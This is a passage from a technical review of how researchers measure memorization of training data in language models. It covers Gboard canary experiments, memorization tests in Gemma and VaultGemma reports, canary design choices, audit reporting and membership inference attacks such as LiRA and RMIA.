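Later in 2020, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues ran the test on real phones for *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*. They trained a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with the same 1.3-million-parameter design. Each round combined clipped updates from 20,000 phones and added noise. The model converged after 2,000 rounds, or about three weeks. They chose the training settings on public Stack Overflow data so that tuning would not reveal anything about users. In a live trial, the model's top suggestion was correct for 11.0 percent of words, compared with 10.2 percent for the older system.

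The researchers could not plant canaries on users' phones, so they added 189 synthetic devices to the training alongside the real ones. Each held 200 sentences, which were copies of one canary, with any remaining sentences taken from a public collection of ordinary text. A canary was on 1, 4 or 16 devices, with 1, 14 or 200 copies on each. There were three canaries for each of the nine combinations, or 27 in total. Each canary was again five random words, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos" (roughly "foreign concerts marketing spoonfuls seconds").

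A real phone can join a training round only under certain conditions, such as being idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and must then wait before joining again. The synthetic devices were always available and never had to wait. Each was expected to take part in 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone, so even the rarest canary would be used in training about 1,150 times.

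Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model the first two words of a canary and ranking the other three against 2 million random phrases. They also ran a beam search from the same two words and checked whether the canary was among the five most likely continuations.

| Devices with the canary | Copies on each | Expected sightings | Approximate ranks of the three canaries | Found by beam search |
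|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
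| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

The model memorized seven of the 27 canaries. Six of these were each on 16 devices, with 14 or 200 copies per device, and the seventh was on four devices, with 14 copies per device. The other canaries with multiple copies on each of four devices all ranked in the top 5,000 of 2 million, which the researchers describe as nearly memorized.

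The number of devices holding a canary mattered more than the total number of times the model encountered it. When a single device held only copies of one canary, the expected number of encounters was 230,000, but the best of the three canaries tested this way ranked only about 270,000th. When a similar number of encounters was spread over 16 devices, all three canaries ranked first. Clipping would produce this pattern, because it caps a device's influence on each round no matter how many copies the device holds.

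Ramaswamy and colleagues describe all nine single-device canaries as far from memorized. This is fair if memorized means extractable, but the model probably retained a trace of one of them. That canary ranked 1,600th out of 2 million, an exposure of about 10 bits. If the model had retained nothing of any of the nine, at least one would rank that high less than 1 percent of the time.

Oddly, canaries with 200 copies per device ranked lower than canaries with 14, whether they were on one device or four. Clipping can explain why extra copies stop increasing memorization, but not why they would reduce it. With three canaries for each combination of device count and copy count, chance is a reasonable explanation. Repeating the experiment would have helped settle this, but the researchers ran it only once because each run took three weeks on real phones.

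A canary test cannot rule out that a stronger attack, such as one that inspects the weights directly, would find more memorized data. But because it runs on the complete system under real conditions, it can reveal bugs or broken assumptions that a mathematical proof of privacy does not cover, since the proof applies only to an algorithm under stated assumptions.

The privacy proof for their training method assumed that the server drew phones uniformly at random from a population of known size. But the server saw only the phones that happened to connect, and the exact population size was unknown. If the assumptions had held, their best estimate of the population, 4 million, would have given an ε of 5.36, but they declined to claim this or any other figure. Even a valid guarantee would have covered one user at a time and guaranteed almost nothing about phrases that appeared on 16 devices. They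 did not consider memorizing those phrases a clear failure, since a keyboard has to learn expressions that enough people use, including people in small language communities.

### Formal guarantees for Gboard

Google solved the sampling problem by changing the training algorithm. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method whose guarantee depends on how many rounds any one phone joins and how far apart those rounds are, rather than on random sampling. A timer can control both by making the phone wait a set number of days before it joins again.

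Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced the first such model, for Spanish, and described it as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal guarantee. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that its ε was 8.9. By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Google had replaced all the older models that lacked guarantees. Neither of these two later announcements reports a new canary test.

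Google has since changed the system again, and the training text now leaves the phone. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones encrypt their text before uploading it, and that only isolated server hardware running an approved program can decrypt it. Google publishes the permitted programs in a public log before any phone uploads data, so outsiders can inspect the code meant to protect privacy. This partly addresses the concern about bugs, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

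Because all the text is collected in advance, the server can also schedule its use more evenly. For one English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system used some phones' data eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The new system used each phone's data at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, which gives a stricter privacy guarantee for the same amount of noise. Daly and colleagues state their guarantees in zCDP, where lower is stricter. In a live trial with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with a guarantee of 0.215 performed about as well as the production model, which had a guarantee of 0.641. The first Spanish model had a guarantee of 0.81. So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way.

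### Memorization tests in reports on large models

Google's reports on its large language models also include memorization tests, but most of these use real training text rather than planted canaries. The evaluator gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's first open Gemma models, applied this test to 10,000 documents from each part of the models' training data, following the method in the 2023 report on PaLM 2, an earlier Google model.

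Later reports used the same test on larger samples. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives memorization rates below 0.1 percent, with higher rates for code, encyclopedia articles and scientific text than for other sources. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives lower rates than for any earlier model in its comparison. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) used more than 700,000 documents. The Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 tests counted both exact copies and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. Neither test found personal information in the reproduced text.

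These tests improve on canaries by using the kind of text the model learned from. However, the evaluator does not choose how often a passage appears in the data and has no set of equally plausible alternatives to rank it against. If a model completes the text of a standard software license, the license may have appeared in its training data thousands of times. Failure to complete a passage is also weak evidence that the model has not memorized it, since many federated canaries passed the ranking test but not beam search. *Gemma 2* states that it uses "a very restricted definition" of memorization, limited to near-copies of training examples.

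*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) combines such a test with a formal privacy guarantee. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start, on the same data as Gemma 2. The researchers sampled about 1 million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. Differential privacy reduced the model's accuracy, which they compare to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

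A count of zero in a million doesn't rule out memorization. If the passages were a simple random sample, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate would be about three in a million. The training data contains 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so that rate would mean about 38,000 memorized sequences.

The formal guarantee provides evidence that sampling cannot, but it applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate item. Protection is therefore weaker for a document that is repeated or long enough to fill several sequences.

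At least one Google report on large-scale training data describes planted canaries. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a multilingual text collection, includes 80,400 canaries designed to look as little as possible like natural text. A quarter are entirely random, and the rest begin with a prefix of 50, 100 or 200 tokens that several canaries share. The report also describes canaries that look more like real text. A developer testing a research model could plant canaries on this scale, with far more than three for each condition.

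### What carries over to a research model

The Gboard test shows that a developer can plant canaries in a production training run without harming the model. A developer training on an archive of internal documents could use the same design, varying the number of authors who mention a canary separately from the number of times each author repeats it, to learn which affects memorization more.

The low exposures are much less likely to carry over to a large research model. The Gboard researchers used five-word canaries because their model could not make good use of a longer context. A large research model can use thousands of tokens, so it can link an odd step count in a memo to the experiment described two pages earlier. A small model is not necessarily safe either, as the test with a social security number planted in financial news showed.

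The number of passes over the data also differs. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low exposures in Smart Compose partly to its huge training set, because the model was trained on each canary fewer times than a model that makes many passes over a small dataset. A company's research archive is much smaller, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on it may make several passes, and the archive may itself contain five drafts of the same memo. In the shuffled Stack Overflow data, with clipping, the ranking test found 28 memorized canaries after 10 passes and 58 after 100.

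The developer would probably also train the model centrally on shuffled text, with no limit on the influence of any one author. Thakkar and colleagues compared four arrangements, and in the one closest to this, the model memorized more than half the canaries. The developer could group documents by author and clip each author's contribution, which would give some protection to a method that only one person had written about. But if 16 colleagues discussed the method in their notes, it would be like the canaries placed on 16 devices, and the Gboard model learned all of those that appeared more than once on each device.

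That result is acceptable for a keyboard, and even desirable, because a phrase many people use is rarely private and helps the model predict what they will type. In a research archive, however, the methods many people write about are often the ones the developer most wants to protect. A research model that behaved like the Gboard model would retain almost nothing of one employee's phone extension, but would still learn the learning-rate schedule the whole team uses.

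## How the design of a canary changes the result

The Gmail and keyboard canaries were random words. If Google had planted different text in the same training runs, it might have measured much more or much less memorization without changing the models. Researchers have since compared many kinds of canary and varied when a canary appears, what its input reveals and which other canaries accompany it. Some of these choices can move a result from chance level to the maximum.

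### Outliers and lookalikes

An outlier canary resembles nothing else in the training data. Training on ordinary documents barely raises its likelihood, so the auditor can attribute even a small gain to the canary itself. Outliers are meant to approximate the worst case, because a model that retains little of the strings that are easiest to detect probably retains even less of an ordinary document.

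A lookalike canary, such as an invented research memo, is closer to the text the developer worries about the model memorizing, but it gives a weaker signal. Training on thousands of real memos raises the probability the model assigns to every plausible memo, whether or not the auditor planted it, which narrows the gap between members and non-members.

The table shows the main constructions. Mitchell and colleagues supply the last three examples, and the others are illustrations.

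| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "wharf 19 tipping candidatura flask" |
| Rare token after ordinary text | "I have two dogs and I love to", then "wainscot" |
| Unseen pair | "zinc Thursday", if both words occur in the data but never in that order |
| New token | Ordinary text, then a token added to the vocabulary for the test |
| Template with random details | "Hi, it's Kim Wells. I'm 55 years old, I live at 801 Leach Isle" |
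| Text sampled from a model at temperature 0.8 | "Union Pacific is reporting unexpected track maintenance on Line 7" |
| Text sampled from a model at temperature 2.0 | "apparently found sinking ships next to Five Finger wharf" |

### Rare tokens and new tokens

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to explain why developers who planted canaries in large models, as Google did for PaLM 2, reported little memorization, while other researchers kept extracting real training text from such models. They attribute the difference to the choice of text, because the developers planted random tokens and the other researchers looked for whatever was easiest to extract.

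Their own canaries consist of an ordinary passage followed by a secret, usually a single token. To choose the secret, they took the rarest tokens in the training data, looked for token pairs that were unlikely given that data, or used a model's least likely continuation. The most extreme method adds new tokens to the vocabulary and uses them only in canaries. A model has a separate row of weights for each token, so it responds very differently to a token it has been trained on than to one it hasn't.

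Panda and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, training each on a canary about once, and flagged the canaries with the lowest loss. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, their canaries gave a true positive rate of 49.6 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for random canaries.

The training objective also affects the result. In tests with GPT-2 XL on a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the true positive rate was 65.4 percent for new-token canaries and 42.0 percent for random ones when the loss covered only the secret. When the loss covered the whole passage, as in pretraining, the rates fell to 33.2 and 1.0 percent. Guessing would also achieve a true positive rate of 1.0 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, so an auditor using random canaries would have found no memorization.

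Longer secrets are easier to detect. With the smallest GPT-2, lengthening a random secret from one token to eight raised the true positive rate from 4.4 to 24.8 percent. A higher learning rate also made detection easier. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, increasing the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised the true positive rate for new-token canaries from 28.2 to 54.6 percent, while the model became slightly less accurate.

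The choice of canary also affects audits of differential privacy. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4 and calculated a lower bound on ε from a single training run. Averaged over four setups, the bound was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. In these audits, putting the secret after random tokens worked better than putting it after ordinary text. They attribute this to ordinary text having natural continuations, which compete with the planted one.

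These are all membership results, and no real document contains a new token. They show how much a training process can retain of a string chosen to be easy to detect, which may be far more than it retains of a memo's sentences. The nearest equivalent to a new token in a research archive is probably a codename that appears in a few internal documents and nowhere else.

### Text sampled at high temperature

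Mitchell and colleagues looked for canaries that are unusual but still resemble the private data. They prompted Gemma 3, an open Google model, to write an email of about 100 words that could have come from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002, and varied the temperature, which controls the randomness in each choice of token. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 at temperature 1 but only 3 to 1 at temperature 2. Unlikely choices accumulate over a whole email. At 0.8 the emails read normally, at 2.0 they start well but become incoherent, and at 3.0 they are mostly a jumble of scripts and languages.

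To use this method, the auditor only needs to know roughly how the private data is formatted. They can therefore read and repeat the canaries without exposing anyone's real text.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for one pass over about 466,000 Enron emails. They planted one type of canary in each run, repeated each canary 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, and scored its first 60 tokens. At ten repetitions, canaries replaced 6.4 percent of the training examples.

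High-temperature canaries were the easiest to identify as members, and the most extreme ones were identified perfectly. Canaries made of random tokens look much the same to a human reader but were harder to identify unless they appeared 30 times. In the reconstruction test, where the model has to produce a canary's last ten tokens, the best temperatures were lower, between 0.8 and 1.5.

A canary that is easy to detect by membership inference can be hard to extract. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the membership score gains about 10 bits, but the model will still output some other token. A token that was already fairly likely needs a much smaller proportional increase to become the most likely choice. No single canary is the worst case for both tests, so an auditor has to choose one that suits the attack being studied.

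The best temperature also depends on how much of the model the developer trains. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Its rank determines its size. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. With the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and ten repetitions, Mitchell and colleagues found that the best temperature for membership tests rose with rank:

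| Trained weights | Easiest canaries to identify |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 4 | Temperature 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Adapter of rank 16 | Temperature 1.5 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | Temperature 2.0 |
| All weights | Every temperature above 1.0, and random tokens |

A small adapter may lack the capacity to learn random tokens while still learning fluent text, so a test with random-token canaries could miss fluent text that the model has memorized. This undermines the argument that outlier canaries test the worst case. A developer who fine-tunes a small adapter on fluent text, such as internal memos, should test with fluent canaries.

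The researchers also trained the smaller model with clipping and very little noise, planting each canary once. The resulting privacy guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. Unlike every older construction, canaries sampled from a model reached the researchers' threshold for a worrying leak, a true positive rate of 75 percent at a false positive rate of 25 percent.

The experiments cover one dataset and one family of models. Canaries generated by the smaller Gemma also allowed perfect identification in the larger one, which is some evidence that canaries transfer between models, but the two share a tokenizer and pretraining data.

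### Auditing synthetic text through a second model

A developer may keep a fine-tuned model private and release only text it generates. To test whether this text still reveals the canaries, Mitchell and colleagues sampled 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model. They trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 on these emails for five passes and ran the usual membership test on this second model. If a canary made related words slightly more common across the collection, the second model could learn this shift even if no single email resembled the canary.

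They compared this with an earlier test that estimates each canary's likelihood from counts of adjacent token pairs in the synthetic text. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Canary | Pair counts, 10 repetitions | Second model, 10 repetitions | Second model, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Sampled at temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
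| Sampled at temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| Half real email, half generated | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Real email | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested |

An auditor who used only pair counts would have found almost nothing in text that was enough to identify up to a third of the canaries. The second model also reconstructed some canary endings. These figures may slightly overstate the attack's success, because in at least one comparison the researchers report the highest score reached during the second model's training. An attacker who didn't already know the members couldn't tell when the score peaked.

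Repetition accounted for most of the difference, and at three repetitions even the second model barely beat chance. Releasing only synthetic text, rather than the model itself, also protected the canaries considerably. For a developer who uses a private research model to generate training text for a public one, the row for real emails is the most relevant. It suggests that a document with many near-identical copies in the archive could leave a detectable trace in the public model, while one that appears only once or twice would be much harder to detect.

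### When the secret is already in the input

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the secret fixed and varied the text around it. In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on Banking77, a set of customer queries that the model must sort by topic. Each canary adds a customer's name and a random four-digit reference code to a query. The model must return the topic, the name and the code. The training loss counts only errors in this response.

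One version showed the code in the input, and the other showed "[redacted]" in its place. The responses were identical, so the code appeared equally often in the text the model was trained to produce. The researchers hid the code when they measured exposure, which can be at most 13.29 bits for four-digit codes.

When the input showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, compared with 0.98 bits for models trained without canaries. When the input hid the code, the median reached the ceiling by 16 appearances, which means at least half the codes ranked first.

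The training loss explains the difference. The code contributes its log-perplexity given the input. If the input doesn't show the code, each digit initially has a probability of about 1/10, so the code's loss is about 13.29 bits. Training can reduce this only by linking the code to something else in the input, such as the customer's name. If the input shows the code, a model that can already copy gives each digit a probability near 1. At 0.99 per digit, the code's loss is about 0.06 bits, so training has almost nothing left to reduce.

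To check that the model was copying, the researchers replaced the visible code with a different one. Models trained on visible codes returned the replacement every time. In a separate test on questions about financial tables, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on each visible code 512 times. It copied every code it was shown, but when the code was hidden, median exposure was only 0.87 bits.

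The researchers also tried inputs that contained the code in encoded form. One encoding writes 2893 as the binary number 00101101001101. Another adds each digit to the one before it, keeps the last digit of the sum and looks up a fruit, which gives "cherry apple kiwi cherry". These inputs determine the code completely, but the model has to decode it. Exposure was generally between the levels for visible and redacted codes. For a model that reads screenshots, when a longer code appeared four times, median exposure was about 1 bit if the code was visible, 6.6 if it was in binary and 14.29, the maximum for that test, if it was redacted.

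Most of the models had not learned to decode the binary strings. After 64 appearances, two smaller Qwen models recovered all 64 training codes from their binary versions but none of 256 new codes. They had at least partly memorized which code belonged to which string. An auditor who leaves out the binary string can miss this. In some runs with up to 512 appearances, the models recovered no codes without the string and all of them with it. A low exposure measured without the cue therefore does not rule out memorization that appears when the cue is present.

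### A result stated next to its derivation

Internal documents often contain both a result and the reasoning behind it. Suppose a memo explains that a run has 52,000 steps and that the learning rate should drop after 80 percent of them, so it drops at step 41,600. A model that can multiply can predict the last number from the other two, so training on the memo does little to make it memorize 41,600. If another memo reports only that dropping the rate at step 41,600 worked best in a series of trials, the model has to memorize the number to predict it.

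The derivation also has to come before the number to help. If the first memo opens with a summary that gives 41,600, the model has to learn the number there and can copy it later. A slide or chat message that quotes the number alone has the same effect. A derivation that is too hard for the model to follow may help only partly, as the encoded cues did.

The experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues support this only by analogy, because their models were not trained on the input. A developer who trains on memos as plain text usually trains on every token, including the first mention of a number. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against treating low exposure for visible codes as a general privacy guarantee.

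Even if the analogy holds, a low exposure for 41,600 is not very reassuring, because the model may well have learned the rule that produces that number, a drop after 80 percent of the steps. The rule would be more useful to a competitor than the number.

### When the canary appears

In their timing experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used redacted codes that each appeared eight times in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They compared a constant learning rate with one that falls along a cosine curve. The table gives median exposure in bits.

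| Position of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, each appearance of a canary updates the weights with the same step size, but later training can partly undo the effect of early appearances. With a cosine schedule that decays to zero, late appearances barely move the weights, because the learning rate has fallen to about 2 percent of its starting value by the time the run is 90 percent complete.

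The two columns differ in more than schedule, because the cosine runs started at twice the constant learning rate. A second set of constant-rate runs gave a median of 5.17 for early canaries, which shows how much these figures can vary. Better evidence comes from four models that read screenshots, where both schedules had the same peak rate. When each canary appeared only twice, placing it later raised exposure at a constant rate and lowered it under cosine decay in all four models. Late canaries still scored lower under cosine decay when the researchers tested each group soon after its last appearance, so that early canaries had no extra time to be forgotten.

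Spacing also affected exposure. In one of these models, two appearances 125 updates apart gave higher exposure than two appearances 16 updates apart, even when the second appearance came at the same point in training in both cases. This may be because the wider gap put the first appearance earlier in the cosine decay, when the learning rate was higher.

Developers don't always train on an archive in random order. If a developer adds the newest memos in a final stage, canaries spread evenly over the whole run won't represent them. The auditor would need to plant canaries in that stage. Depending on the learning rate there, the newest memos could be the best or the worst memorized.

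### The company a canary keeps

Auditors often plant canaries at several doses, meaning different numbers of appearances, in one run and plot exposure against dose. This saves computing time, but it can make low doses look far more dangerous than they are. With GPT-OSS-20B, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a median exposure of 3.36 bits when all 64 canaries appeared four times. The median for canaries at that dose reached the ceiling of 13.29 bits when others in the run appeared 16, 32 and 64 times.

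The mixed runs contained 1,856 canary examples, compared with 256 in the others, so the model had more practice at linking names to codes and trained on fewer ordinary queries. The experiment can't separate these effects. The screenshot tests had the same problem but kept the position of each low-dose canary fixed. In one model, adding higher-dose canaries raised median exposure from 4.11 to 6.99 bits after one appearance and from 9.97 bits to the ceiling after two. The largest model was an exception, as its median after one appearance fell slightly.

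A further test kept the total number of canaries constant. The researchers planted two groups of 64 canaries in Qwen3-4B, each canary appearing eight times, and changed only when the second group appeared. When the second group's last appearances came before the first group's instead of after, exposure rose for 86 percent of the first group, by a median of 4.77 bits. Without the second group, the first group's exposure was between these two levels.

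Familiarity with the format from the earlier canaries seems insufficient to explain the higher exposure, and repetition appears to matter, although only one training run tested this. In that run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each replaced the second group, so the model encountered the format just as often. Median exposure was 1.16 bits, compared with 1.91 with no second group and 7.21 with the repeated canaries.

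Exposure can rise in this way without making a secret easier to extract. In the screenshot tests, adding canaries did not change how many codes the models could produce when each code had appeared once or twice. When each code had appeared 16 times, the largest model ranked 199 of 216 codes first but produced only 73 of them.

A mixed-dose run can therefore overstate the memorization of a rare string. The Gboard test also mixed nine combinations of devices and copies in one run, although its model may be too small for the effect to occur. A test could also understate memorization. For example, a research archive full of experiment names paired with arbitrary run numbers might train a model to memorize such pairs, and a few isolated canaries in a cleaner test corpus would not reproduce that effect.

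### Filters and side effects

A canary can also fail because it never reaches training intact. Developers usually clean their data first, and cleaning often removes text with the properties that make a good canary. Deduplication could reduce a canary planted 16 times to a single copy. A quality filter that discards improbable text would probably reject random tokens and emails sampled at temperature 3.0. Privacy software that masks identification numbers could mask a planted one. In each case the model would show low exposure, and the auditor might attribute this to the training process instead of the cleaning.

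Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier work in which deduplication reduced memorization. But in their own experiments they put canaries directly into prepared training sets, as Mitchell and colleagues did, so neither study measures how many canaries would survive real data cleaning.

An auditor can test the cleaning filter by planting canaries in the raw archive and counting the copies that remain in the final training files. If a canary disappears, that is evidence that the filter works on text of that kind. But it doesn't show that the filter would remove a memo saved as five drafts with different wording, because a process that deletes identical copies may leave all five. The auditor should also insert some canaries after cleaning to test the training process itself.

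Canaries can also change the model being audited. When Panda and colleagues added new-token canaries to a set of conversations, per-token perplexity (lower is better) rose from 16.1 to 16.7. They consider this increase small, and a developer could delete the new tokens afterwards. Canaries with random or rare tokens had almost no effect in their tests with differential privacy. Mitchell and colleagues found that many repetitions of canaries sampled at temperature 2.0 or above made the model worse at predicting real emails. Canaries also made the synthetic emails less realistic. Real emails used as canaries did the least harm, but using them requires access to private data.

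Schwarzschild and colleagues found the clearest damage in an extreme test where canaries with binary codes made up half the training data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B could copy all 256 new codes when they appeared as plain digits, but afterwards it could copy only 22. Smaller numbers of canaries are unlikely to cause such damage, and in the screenshot tests accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points even when canaries made up 46 percent of the data.

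Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use. A developer who can't accept any side effects from the canaries could train a second model with identical settings, at roughly twice the cost.

### What an audit report must state

Suppose a developer reports a median exposure of 3.7 bits for canaries that appeared eight times. At a constant learning rate, GPT-OSS-20B had almost exactly this median for early canaries and the maximum exposure for late ones. A reader therefore needs to know the conditions under which the figure was measured to interpret it. The entries below describe an imaginary audit of a research model.

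| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Canary text | An invented memo ending in a random four-digit code, with one memo printed in full |
| Input during training | The code appears only once, at the end, and nothing before it reveals the code |
| Input during testing | The same memo up to the code, plus a version that shows a different code earlier in the text |
| Tokens that count toward the loss | All of them |
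| Comparison set | All 10,000 codes, with a ceiling of 13.29 bits |
| Dose | Eight copies planted in the raw archive, eight found in the final training files |
| Timing | Evenly spaced over 20,000 updates, with cosine decay to zero and testing after the last update |
| Other canaries | 63 more at the same dose and none at other doses, making 512 of 200,000 documents |
| Control | 64 similar memos left out of training |
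| Results | Median and spread of exposure for each run, and the number of codes the model produced |
| Side effects | Error on unseen memos with and without canaries |

An audit should list the number of runs separately, because canaries in one run share the same weights and training order. Pooling 192 measurements from three runs shows how much canaries differ, but provides only three independent trials of the training process.

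Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to also test plausible alternatives, including different timings and mixtures of canaries. For a research model, these alternatives should be based on the documents in the archive. If the most important memos are recent, state their results beside the derivation and exist in several drafts, the auditor should plant canaries with those properties. A low score for random codes spread evenly over training would be weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized such memos.

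## Testing whether a real document was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a real research memo was in the training data, rather than using a canary that imitates one. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack for machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They attacked classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

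Researchers usually summarize an attack's accuracy by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

### Scores from one or two models

The simplest attack flags a document as training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. The loss is the log-perplexity divided by the number of tokens. This attack wrongly flags many documents that weren't in the training data, because some text, like the nursery rhyme, is easy for any model to predict.

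Min-K% probability averages the log-probabilities of the K percent of tokens that the model rates least likely. The idea is that unseen text is more likely to contain a few tokens with very low probability. Suppose eight tokens in a ten-token sentence have a loss of 1 bit each and the other two have losses of 9 and 11 bits. The average loss is 2.8 bits, but with K set to 20 the score is −10. A sentence whose ten tokens each have a loss of 2.8 bits has the same average loss but a score of −2.8, so it looks much more like a member of the training data. This makes a memo with an unusual step count harder to detect, because the number is likely to lower the score even if training on the memo made it somewhat more probable.

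A reference model corrects directly for how hard a document is to predict. The score is the document's log-likelihood under the target model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. Mitchell and colleagues use a score of this kind, with the model before fine-tuning as the reference.

The reference matters more than the choice of tokens, at least for fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested these attacks on three datasets and three models. The reference score had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with about 0.65 for the plain loss and slightly less for a refined version of Min-K%.

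### Shadow models

An ideal reference would be the target model with one difference, that it never trained on the memo. A shadow model approximates this. The auditor trains it in the same way as the target, on data from the same source, and decides which documents go in. (Many papers also call these reference models.)

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many shadow models, half of them trained with the document and half without it. The auditor records each model's loss on the document, fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not, and compares the height of the two curves at the target model's loss:

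LiRA(x) = p_in(target's loss on x) / p_out(target's loss on x)

Suppose a memo's loss averages 2.80 in the models trained without it and 2.70 in the models trained with it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss on the memo is 2.70, the ratio is about 7.4, which is fair evidence of membership. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the same loss gives a ratio of only 1.13. Training on the memo had the same average effect in both cases, but in the second the ordinary variation between training runs hides it.

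This attack takes a lot of computing. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 shadow models for most of their attacks, each as large as the target and trained on as much data. The attack therefore took about 128 times as much computing as training the target. The same shadow models can be used to test every document in a common pool. Each model trains on a random half of the pool, so about half of the models will have trained on any given document. Adding more models brings diminishing returns, as doubling the number trained with each document from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent.

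RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, aims to do more with fewer shadow models. It takes a statistic such as the target's confidence on the document and divides it by the shadow models' average:

α(x) = confidence of target on x / average confidence of shadow models on x

It then computes the same ratio for a large set of other documents z. The score is the share of these documents for which α(x)/α(z) reaches a chosen threshold, often 1. With a threshold of 1, a score of 0.97 means that the memo's probability under the target model, relative to its probability under the shadow models, is at least as high as the same ratio for 97 percent of the comparison documents.

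In a test by Hayes and colleagues with four shadow models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA had 0.594. With many shadow models, LiRA did better, with 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. RMIA also needs a large comparison set when false positives must be rare. With 10,000 comparison documents, its score moves in steps of one ten-thousandth, so it can't usefully separate documents at a false positive rate of one in a million.

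### Results on pretrained models

Early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models, but many of these results came from how the researchers had chosen the documents. The popular benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after January 1, 2023 as non-members. An article about an event in 2023 can therefore be identified as a non-member from its text alone. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues exploited this by training a simple classifier on word counts, with no access to the language model. It identified 94.7 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark.

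A developer could easily make this mistake with an internal archive. If the training data ends in June, memos from July are guaranteed non-members, but they also mention newer projects. A test that appears to separate them from the June memos may only be detecting the date.

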